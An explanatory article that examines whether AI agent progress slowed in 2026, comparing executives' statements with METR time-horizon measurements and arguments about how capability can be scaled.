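# Has progress in AI agents slowed? Executives' claims and the measured record

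## What an AI agent is, and what "slowed" can mean

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. It is built on an AI model, usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Companies use agents to write and repair software, handle customers' refunds and complaints, gather material for research, and operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard.

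During 2026 the heads of AI companies gave conflicting accounts of how fast agents were improving. Tests, company records and field studies can partly settle the factual disagreements, but some of the conflict comes from ambiguous wording. "Progress in agents" can refer to at least three quantities, and "slowed" can mean at least four things for each, so two people can disagree about whether the same numbers show a slowdown and both be right.

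### How an agent works

Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. *AI agents that matter* points out that a thermostat meets this definition. Current usage is narrower but varies. Willison complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on an Anthropic article of the same name, that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. The Anthropic article, published in December 2024, separates agents from "workflows". In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model fills in each one, whereas in an agent the model's output determines which tool runs next.

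Shivam writes in *AI in 2026* that a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, whereas an agent can search for flights, compare them, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the user approves.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a Friday flight from London to Lisbon for under £150. The agent's model cannot open a web page by itself, so it relies on a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a list of tools: a flight search, a form filler and a payment function. The model outputs a request to run one of them, such as a search for Friday flights. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. If the cheapest fare is £210, the model may then output a request to search Thursday evening instead. This loop repeats until the flight is booked, the user steps in, or the agent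 reaches a limit its developer set, such as a maximum number of steps.

Mistakes can compound in such a loop. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and nothing repairs an error, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time. The agent can reduce this problem by observing the result of each step, because an error message or an empty search result gives it a chance to try again.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can improve an agent even when the model stays the same. When Anthropic built an agent for a well-known set of programming problems, the model kept making mistakes with file locations after the agent had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool so that it accepted only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped.

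Success also needs a definition. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Capability, reliability and deployment

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time under test conditions. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds on repeats of the same or a similar task. Deployment is the use of agents for real work. For the flight agent, capability is whether it can book the Lisbon trip, and reliability is whether it books the trip every Friday, even when the airline has rearranged its form. Deployment is how many travellers use it to book their trips.

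An agent's capability and reliability can differ widely. If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98%. Anthropic calculates that its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%. The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who can discard failed attempts, while the lower one is relevant to an airline's customers, who need the agent to succeed every time.

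A different agent might always succeed on three quarters of its tasks and always fail on the rest. Its average score would also be 75%, but so would its chance of succeeding three times in a row on a randomly chosen task, and its users could learn which tasks not to give it. An average success rate does not distinguish these two agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize it for this, among other reasons, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one highly reliable within its limits. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

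Deployment can lag behind capability. People may hold back work that an agent could do, out of caution or habit or because the agent lacks access to the right systems. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Among the company's own staff, the success rate of its coding agent Claude Code on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those users work for the company that makes the product, so the figures are a poor guide to other workplaces, but they show that delegation habits can change within months.

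Agents can also be deployed before they are reliable. The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, warns against confusing adoption with maturity. It cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents used agents or planned to. Because that figure includes people who only plan to use agents, it provides little evidence of how well agents work.

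### Four meanings of "slowed"

Someone who says that progress has slowed may mean any of the following:

1. The level has stopped rising. Today's agents can do no more than those of some months ago.
2. The growth rate has fallen. Agents still improve, but at a lower rate than before.
3. The growth rate has not risen. Agents improve no faster than they did.
4. Progress has fallen short of someone's expectation.

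A halt is the strongest of these claims, because it means that the rate of improvement has fallen to zero and therefore has not risen. But a rate that has not risen may have stayed the same, so the lack of a rise does not imply a fall or a halt. A shortfall is a different sort of claim because it compares the record with a forecast, and the forecast may have been wrong.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, but an executive had expected it to double every two months.

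| Month | Actual horizon | Expected horizon | Actual as share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 100% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 16 hours | 25% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 64 hours | 12.5% |

At month 4 the executive sees agents that manage two-hour tasks, but he had planned for four-hour tasks. He can truthfully say that agents "haven't accelerated" and that they have disappointed him. Yet their level has doubled and their growth rate hasn't changed. If he keeps his forecast, he will be more disappointed every month, although nothing about the agents has got worse. Mark Zuckerberg made a remark of this form to Meta's staff in July 2026, when he said that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" (Aaj News, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*).

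An executive can be disappointed by progress even when it is accelerating. If the doubling time had just shrunk from six months to four, agents would be improving faster, but the same executive would still be behind his plan. A sceptic who had expected no progress could be impressed even if progress were slowing.

Four months is a short time to detect a change of pace. If the doubling time is four months, that period contains one doubling. Measurements at its start and end give one growth rate, and at least two rates are needed to show a change.

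### The choice of axis

Whether progress appears to be accelerating or steady also depends on the chart's axis. On a linear axis, where each centimetre stands for the same number of hours, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 curves upwards ever more steeply, because the gains are one hour, then two, then four. On a logarithmic axis, where each centimetre multiplies the number of hours by the same factor, the same series is a straight line.

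The choice of scale can change whether progress appears to have slowed. Suppose the horizon had gone from 1 hour to 2, 3 and 4 at the same dates. It would have grown steadily in hours, but its percentage growth would have fallen from 100% to 50% to 33%. The usual convention for time horizons is to count doublings, so a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth and a shrinking one means acceleration. This convention describes growth in hours, and equal steps on either scale may not correspond to equal gains in what agents can do.

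### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis argues in the essay *General capability* (August 2026) that they do not, and that no existing measure would do better. Saying that capability is accelerating, or hitting a wall, requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit always represents the same increase, as with degrees Celsius for temperature. Saying that one system is "twice as capable" as another also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has and Celsius lacks.

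Measuring AI capability takes two inferences, one from a score to the skill that the test samples, and another from that skill to the capability people care about. Rankings tend to stay the same through both. A pupil who scores six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores four, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is 50% better.

More elaborate measures do not escape. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised sets of test tasks) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Its formula is

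score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% corresponds to one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% to two units. Those sizes come from the curve. Lewis notes that a straight line with its ends cut off fits the data about equally well, and on a straight line the second rise would be only about 1.65 times the first. He grants that this particular choice hardly alters the broad trend.

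Lewis's larger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Both the ECI and the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, show faster growth from 2024. Developers introduced "reasoning" models then, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. The same gain in ability produces a bigger gain in score on a sharper test, so the tests might account for part of the acceleration. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because Epoch's formula may correctly adjust for the sharper tests, in which case the acceleration was real.

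Time horizons look like the best candidate for a real unit because an hour is a fixed length of time, but Lewis objects to treating capability as proportional to them. In the figures he uses, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this one version change would have added more capability than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. This follows from exponential growth. In the example above, the step from four hours to eight adds as much as everything from zero to four.

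He proposes that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in the horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the outside testers on some tasks taken from METR's work.

One could instead accept the odd conclusion. For an employer who cares about how many hours of work he can hand over in one go, the step from four hours to eight may be worth as much as all the earlier steps together. But that is a judgement about what is valuable to him, and another user could reasonably judge differently.

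### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons that need only order are still valid under this argument. One can still say that a newer agent is better than an older one, or that agents have passed a milestone. In an earlier post on the same difficulty, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) accepts benchmark scores for rough ranking and for tracking milestones, but distrusts them as evidence that progress is slowing or has jumped.

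Three of the four meanings of "slowed" can be tested however the vertical axis is scaled. A claim that the level has stopped rising requires only knowing which results are higher, though the test must still have room for higher scores, since agents that already score 100% could keep improving without the score changing. A claim that agents fell short of a forecast can be tested if the forecast and the result use the same measure, because two hours is less than four however much ability each hour represents. A claim of delay is measured in calendar time, so the executive's four-hour agents arrive at month 8 instead of month 4 on any vertical scale.

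Claims that the growth rate has fallen, or has failed to rise, are harder to defend. They can hold for a named measure in its own units, for example "the time horizon on METR's tasks doubled every four months", but extending them to capability in general needs a separate argument. Lewis does allow rough comparisons between very unequal gaps. People can tell that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, even without an agreed unit of democracy. Similarly, one might say that agents improved far more over three years than over one particular month.

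People still disagree about how much weight to give time horizons. Vaintrob has fewer reservations about them than Lewis, and counts them among measures with natural units, along with the profits agents earn and how much they speed up human workers. Lewis concludes that economic figures are perhaps the least bad summary, because a doubling of revenue or unemployment matters in itself. But measuring a trend in real units doesn't make it safe to extrapolate. In the discussion under the essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one reader agreed that revenue is a good number and added that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

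## What technology leaders have said about the pace of agents

### Zuckerberg's town hall

On 2 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told employees at a town hall that the "trajectory of the agentic development over at least the last four months" had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected". He added that the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". The main account of the meeting is Reuters' *AI agent tech progressing slower than expected, says Mark Zuckerberg*, which is based on a recording Reuters heard.

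In January and February, more than four months before the early July town hall, Meta's executives began to plan a reorganisation. They were "super optimistic" about tools like Anthropic's Claude Code, and Zuckerberg's "top people" worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10% of its global workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to teams working on AI. According to Reuters, the changes were meant to help pay for AI infrastructure, on which Meta may spend as much as $145 billion this year, and to prepare the company to benefit from AI-assisted work. Zuckerberg conceded at the town hall that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had misjudged its timing. He expected Meta to begin seeing more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months.

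Zuckerberg clearly asserted only one of the four meanings of "slowed", that progress fell short of a forecast. He may also have asserted that the growth rate had not risen, but "in the way that we expected" leaves room for some acceleration that was smaller or later than Meta had planned for. Wheatley (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, quoted him without the "really", which removed some of the hedging. Zuckerberg did not say in either version that agents had stopped improving or were improving more slowly than before.

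### Whose agents he meant

"Agentic development" could refer to the agents the whole industry builds, to Meta's own agents, or to how much Meta was gaining from using agents in its work. Each reading needs different evidence. Tests of the leading agents are evidence about the industry, and Meta's product launches are evidence about its own agents, but only records of what Meta's staff produce could show how much the company gained from using agents.

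The reference to Claude Code suggests that the remark was about the industry as a whole, since Anthropic makes that tool and Meta's forecast therefore rested at least partly on other companies' progress. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* interprets the remark more narrowly, to mean that Meta's own agents were behind and that executives had expected faster progress across Meta's products. The quoted words do not mention products, but the narrower interpretation has some independent support. Wheatley recalls that in January Zuckerberg had promised investors new models and products "over the coming months" and had singled out shopping agents. No shopping agents had appeared on Facebook or Instagram by the day of the town hall.

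Zuckerberg was most likely referring to Meta's gains from using agents, because he was explaining why a reorganisation had not yet brought the expected benefits. *מטא מכה את התחזיות* (2026), an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, relays a Reuters report on Project OT, a Meta plan for agents to replace a considerable part of employees' work. In some scenarios, some teams would shrink by up to 60% and small groups of skilled staff would supervise the agents. Meta retreated from the plan amid investors' doubts, employees' opposition and the limits of the technology, though it is unclear how much each contributed. It is also unclear how closely Project OT matched the plans of January and February. But if Meta was considering cuts on that scale, agents could have improved quickly and still fallen short of the company's hopes.

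Gains from using agents also depend on more than the agents themselves. Employees have to learn to delegate, and thousands at Meta had changed jobs only weeks earlier, while colleagues were leaving. A company in that position might see little benefit for a while even from excellent agents. So if Zuckerberg was talking about Meta's gains, his remark is weak evidence about how fast agents were improving anywhere else.

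### Meta's results since July

Zuckerberg's window of three to six months runs from early October 2026 to early January 2027, but his public tone changed well before October. On 29 July, when Meta published its second-quarter results, he said that "AI is accelerating our core business today" and that results were "already showing" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*). This does not contradict what he had told staff four weeks earlier, because Meta's core business is advertising, and a system that predicts which advert a person will click is not an agent in the sense used here.

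When Meta released its third-quarter results on 21 October, Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" and "we're seeing velocity across the board". Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% on a year earlier. Operating income fell by 37%, but would have risen by about 11% without a $9.89 billion legal charge. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was -$2.12 billion. The quarter ended on 30 September, just before the window opened, so these accounts cannot be used to check the forecast. The fourth-quarter accounts will cover nearly all of the window.

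Revenue will be a poor guide to progress in AI agents. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta credited its AI investments with "substantial incremental advertising revenue". The company said that its advertising models and its AI-based understanding of users had contributed to an 8.3% rise in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% rise in conversions, which occur when someone acts on an advert, for instance by buying the product. These are large gains for an advertising company, but Meta could have made them without any working agents.

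Muse, a personal agent for adults that helps with schedules, shopping and other everyday plans, is more relevant because it goes some way towards the shopping agents promised in January. Meta launched it in August, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), or in September, according to TheWrap. Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, and that about 25% of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. These figures measure deployment, but not how often Muse completes a purchase correctly or whether its users would trust it with an expensive one.

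Muse also takes a lot of computing power to run. Zuckerberg said Meta expected to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold in the next year, which would make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale", according to KSAT. Profits from Meta's most prominent agent would therefore come after the period in which he had told staff to expect "more significant benefits", though he may not have meant profits from Muse.

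Meta has also released Muse Code, a coding agent that Globes describes as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading products, and Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". If that description is right, Meta was behind the frontier when he spoke in July. Its own agents could therefore have disappointed him while other companies' agents advanced on schedule.

Meta's published accounts do not separate out the work that agents did, so they show little about the gains from agents in the company's own work. At the end of September Meta had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year before. Revenue was up 26%, so revenue per employee had risen by nearly half. But layoffs account for much of the fall in staff, and revenue rose because Meta sold more adverts at higher prices. By late October Meta had delivered agent products and many people had tried them, but it had not shown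 that agents were repaying their cost or doing the work of the people who had left.

### Karpathy's complaint about immature agents

In October 2025, nine months before the town hall, Andrej Karpathy gave a harsher assessment in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy is a founding member of OpenAI and a former senior director of AI at Tesla. "Overall, the models are not there," he said, and he accused the industry of pretending that its results were amazing when they were "slop" (Roytburg, 2025, *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*).

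He complained mostly about reliability. In Roytburg's summary, he said agents gave brittle and unpredictable results, reasoned too little, had a limited view of the software they were operating and struggled to use tools correctly. He also thought public demonstrations, benchmark competitions and code-writing tests made agents look more capable than they were, because developers could optimise for them without solving harder problems such as planning over long periods.

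Karpathy was saying that agents fell short of what companies claimed for them, not that progress had slowed. In the same interview he called the models "amazing" and the remaining problems "surmountable". He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was about a decade away, and he later wrote that ten years should count as a "very bullish" estimate. Agents can be poor and still be improving quickly. His verdict also predates every agent released in 2026, so it cannot support Zuckerberg's remark about the spring of that year.

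Karpathy's view conflicts with the enthusiasm of the time. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had called 2025 "the year of AI agents". Karpathy disagreed with him if Huang meant that agents had become dependable that year. But if Huang meant that companies had begun to build and sell them in large numbers, both could be right, and Karpathy's worry about slop accumulating in the world's software would be more pressing.

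Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI research, made a more fundamental criticism a few weeks before Karpathy's interview, when he called large language models a "dead end". His claim is about what the method can eventually achieve, and it is compatible with any of the growth rates under dispute, because agents built on language models could improve rapidly for years and still never reach human-level intelligence.

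### Rapid growth and faster growth

Several people at the leading AI companies described 2026 very differently from Zuckerberg. Some said only that progress is fast, which is compatible with an unchanged growth rate, while others said that progress has sped up.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is among those who say agents are progressing quickly. He published *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, on 4 May, in the middle of the four months Zuckerberg referred to. In it, he called progress on time horizons "extremely striking" and listed METR's estimates (Clark, 2026).

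| Year | Model | 50% time horizon | Multiple of previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 10 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (High) | about 6 hours | 9 |
| 2026, to early May | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 2 |

The last column, calculated from Clark's rounded figures, is fairly constant over the three full years, which means growth was exponential and very fast but steady. The table can't test Zuckerberg's remark directly, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, before his four months began. According to Clark, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, considers about 100 hours possible by the end of 2026. That would look more like an acceleration, since it is nearly 17 times the 2025 figure.

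Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also described a continuing exponential in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written in June for people concerned with AI legislation. He wrote that AI was "advancing at a lightning pace" (Amodei, 2026). In four years, he said, models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He based his expectations on scaling laws, the long-observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power. He claimed that a trend more than a decade old was still holding, which implies that progress had not stopped and its growth rate had not fallen.

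On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website (Pachocki, 2026). He recalls the night in mid-2023 when early results on training reasoning models persuaded him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". "Based on internal results", he strongly expects that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. If development continues on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude".

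Pachocki denies that progress has halted and expects it not to slow, but he does not say whether the growth rate had risen by September. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary that reproduces long passages of the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki's sentence as an expectation of recursive self-improvement "in a few years", which is more definite than "could be sustained". The evidence was internal, so outsiders could not check it from the essay.

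Pachocki also says that OpenAI believed it could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but gave priority to recursive self-improvement and to AI systems that do safety research. Abilities can therefore advance at different speeds partly because developers prioritize some over others. An agent for AI research might improve quickly while a shopping agent hardly changed, and neither would show how fast agents were improving in general.

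The same week, OpenAI published an account of how AI was speeding up the company's research. It said its agents did three days of work for every day worked by one of its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This ratio measures deployment at one company. It could rise because agents became more capable or because OpenAI ran more copies of the same ones.

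The clearest claim of acceleration came later in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster". He attributed this primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His claim that the growth rate has risen goes further than his June essay.

Amodei gives no unit or figure for "drastically faster" in that passage. June to mid-September is also less than one doubling at the rate used in the earlier example, so a series of time horizons could hardly reveal a change so soon. He may have had other evidence, since he can see how quickly Anthropic's own research advances and what its unreleased models can do. An outside group later found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development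 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That supports the general direction of his claim, but a comparison between two years doesn't show that the change began in the summer.

Amodei linked to Pachocki's essay to show that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, so the two statements are not fully independent. Pachocki's sentence about pace is also more cautious than Amodei's claim, because he wrote about what progress could lead to.

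In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". This time he was comparing the present with the years since Anthropic's founding, when the company settled on its strategy. AI could be moving faster than it did in those years without having sped up since June, so the statement adds little to his claim about the summer.

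### Calls to slow down

When Amodei uses the word "slow" in his essays, he is mostly making a proposal. He thinks progress is too fast and wants companies to improve their models less quickly so that safety work can keep up. Headlines about an AI "slowdown" in late 2026 often refer to that proposal, not to a drop in the pace of progress.

Other leaders supported him without adding evidence about pace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the matter had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the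 Hardest Test* also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. All three presumably believed that AI was advancing quickly, since they supported pacing it, but someone can consider the present rate dangerous whether or not it has risen.

The leaders' open letters and essays of July, listed in Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, were also about policy. On 14 July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test models before release, and on 24 July Huang argued for open models, which anyone can download and modify. On 28 July Zuckerberg called for wide access to "personal superintelligence", less than four weeks after he had told his staff that agents were behind schedule. These statements are compatible, because he could hope for superintelligence in the future while being disappointed with agents' progress in the spring.

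Deliberate delays may complicate later measurements, because on a chart they would look the same as technical difficulties. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the time horizon of Anthropic's models doubles every four months and the delay postpones the next release by six weeks, the company would be about a fifth below its trend on the original release date.

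### Which statements contradict each other

The table sets out each statement with its audience and subject. Its last column relates each one to the four meanings of "slowed".

| Speaker and date | Audience | What the statement concerns | Position on "slowed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Podcast listeners | Quality and reliability of agents at that time | Asserts a shortfall against the industry's claims |
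| Clark, May 2026 | Newsletter readers | METR's time horizons | Denies a halt; his yearly figures show roughly steady growth |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Readers interested in policy | AI capability in general | Denies a halt or a fall |
| Zuckerberg, 2 July 2026 | Meta's staff | "Agentic development" since about March | Asserts a shortfall, and possibly no rise |
| Pachocki, 6 September 2026 | The public | General capability, judged from internal results | Denies a halt; expects no fall |
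| Amodei, September 2026 | The public and governments | Frontier AI since about the summer | Asserts a rise in the growth rate |
| Altman, September 2026 | The public | How fast companies should advance | Takes no position |
| Zuckerberg, 21 October 2026 | Investors | Meta's business and products | Says investments are paying off; takes no position on agents' growth rate |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | The public and lawmakers | AI now compared with earlier years | Asserts faster progress over a long period |

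Zuckerberg's statement in July and Amodei's in September seem to differ the most, but they cover periods that barely overlap. Zuckerberg was describing early March to the start of July, and Amodei was describing about June onwards. Both could be right if agents improved at a steady rate in the spring and a faster rate in the summer.

Amodei and Zuckerberg also had access to different evidence. Amodei could observe Anthropic's internal models and their effect on its research, while Meta's staff had Meta's own agents and whatever other companies had released. If an improvement reaches customers months after a developer starts using it internally, the developer will notice an acceleration before its customers do. And if Zuckerberg meant Meta's gains from agents, the two claims don't contradict each other, because agents can improve faster while a company that is busy reorganising gets little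 from them.

Pachocki's and Amodei's statements are closer in date and subject, and both spoke from inside frontier developers. A speed that "could be sustained" is in some tension with progress that is "drastically faster", but whether the two conflict depends on the baseline. Pachocki was looking back over three years, and "this speed" may already have included any increase during the summer.

If Zuckerberg was speaking of the whole industry and meant that agents had not accelerated at all, he and Amodei still disagree about June, and also about the spring if the acceleration began earlier than Amodei's "roughly this summer" suggests. Settling the disagreement would take measurements of the same kind of task from before March until after September, with enough models in each part of that period to estimate two growth rates.

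## Standardised tests of agent capability

The best-known repeated measurements of agents come from METR, whose time horizons Clark quoted in May. METR's series becomes unreliable in the spring of 2026, the period Zuckerberg was talking about, but Epoch AI's index covers those months and gives a rough indication of whether progress slowed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a person from one second to about 30 hours.

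| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

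To measure how long the tasks take humans, the researchers hired skilled professionals who had an average of about five years' relevant experience but did not know the particular project. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers used the times from the successful ones. On tasks of a minute or longer, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

Agents then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored their results. Agents tend to succeed on most of the short tasks and few of the long ones, so the researchers summarised each agent's record with a falling S-shaped curve:

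P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function that Epoch also uses. h and β are fitted values, the ones that best match the agent's successes and failures. β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6.

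| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task starts at one hour or ten. This agent would reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

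The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and the agent may finish in minutes. The success rate is an average across tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed on half of its attempts at a particular one-hour task.

### The doubling times

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months and reached about 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They thought growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence was weak.

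By August 2025 the case that progress was speeding up was a little stronger. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025 than for the whole series. In January 2026 METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised edition with more long tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months.

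| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
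| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | latest edition | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

The two January figures come from the same measurements and differ only in the starting year, but one implies more than twice as much annual growth as the other.

METR changed the tasks between the estimates in the last two rows, so the increase in doubling time from 89 days to about 110 does not establish that growth slowed during 2026. METR had warned in January that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition". Showing a slowdown would require comparing old and new models on the same tasks over matching periods. The same caution applies to the apparent speed-up between March 2025 and January 2026, though other measures support it.

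Greenblatt was disappointed in much the same way as Zuckerberg. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Progress that fast might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, he saw growth perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

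### Why recent horizons are so uncertain

The original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's (2026) progress report for February. That was long enough to measure the agents of early 2025. But once an agent succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any task in the set, and researchers have to extrapolate beyond their data.

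Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The extra tasks still narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate in the old edition to 2.3 times in the new one.

With so few long tasks, a couple of lucky runs can shift the result substantially. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 take a person 16 hours and that β is again 0.6. An agent that completes 19 of them has a horizon of about 27 hours. If it completes two more, its horizon is about 38 hours. At a doubling time of four months, those two successes look like about two months of progress.

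In January 2026, METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had managed a little under five hours, so the interval ranged from almost no improvement to a more than thirteenfold one.

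The ranking of the two models is more certain than the size of the gap between them, but a claim of acceleration depends on the size of that gap.

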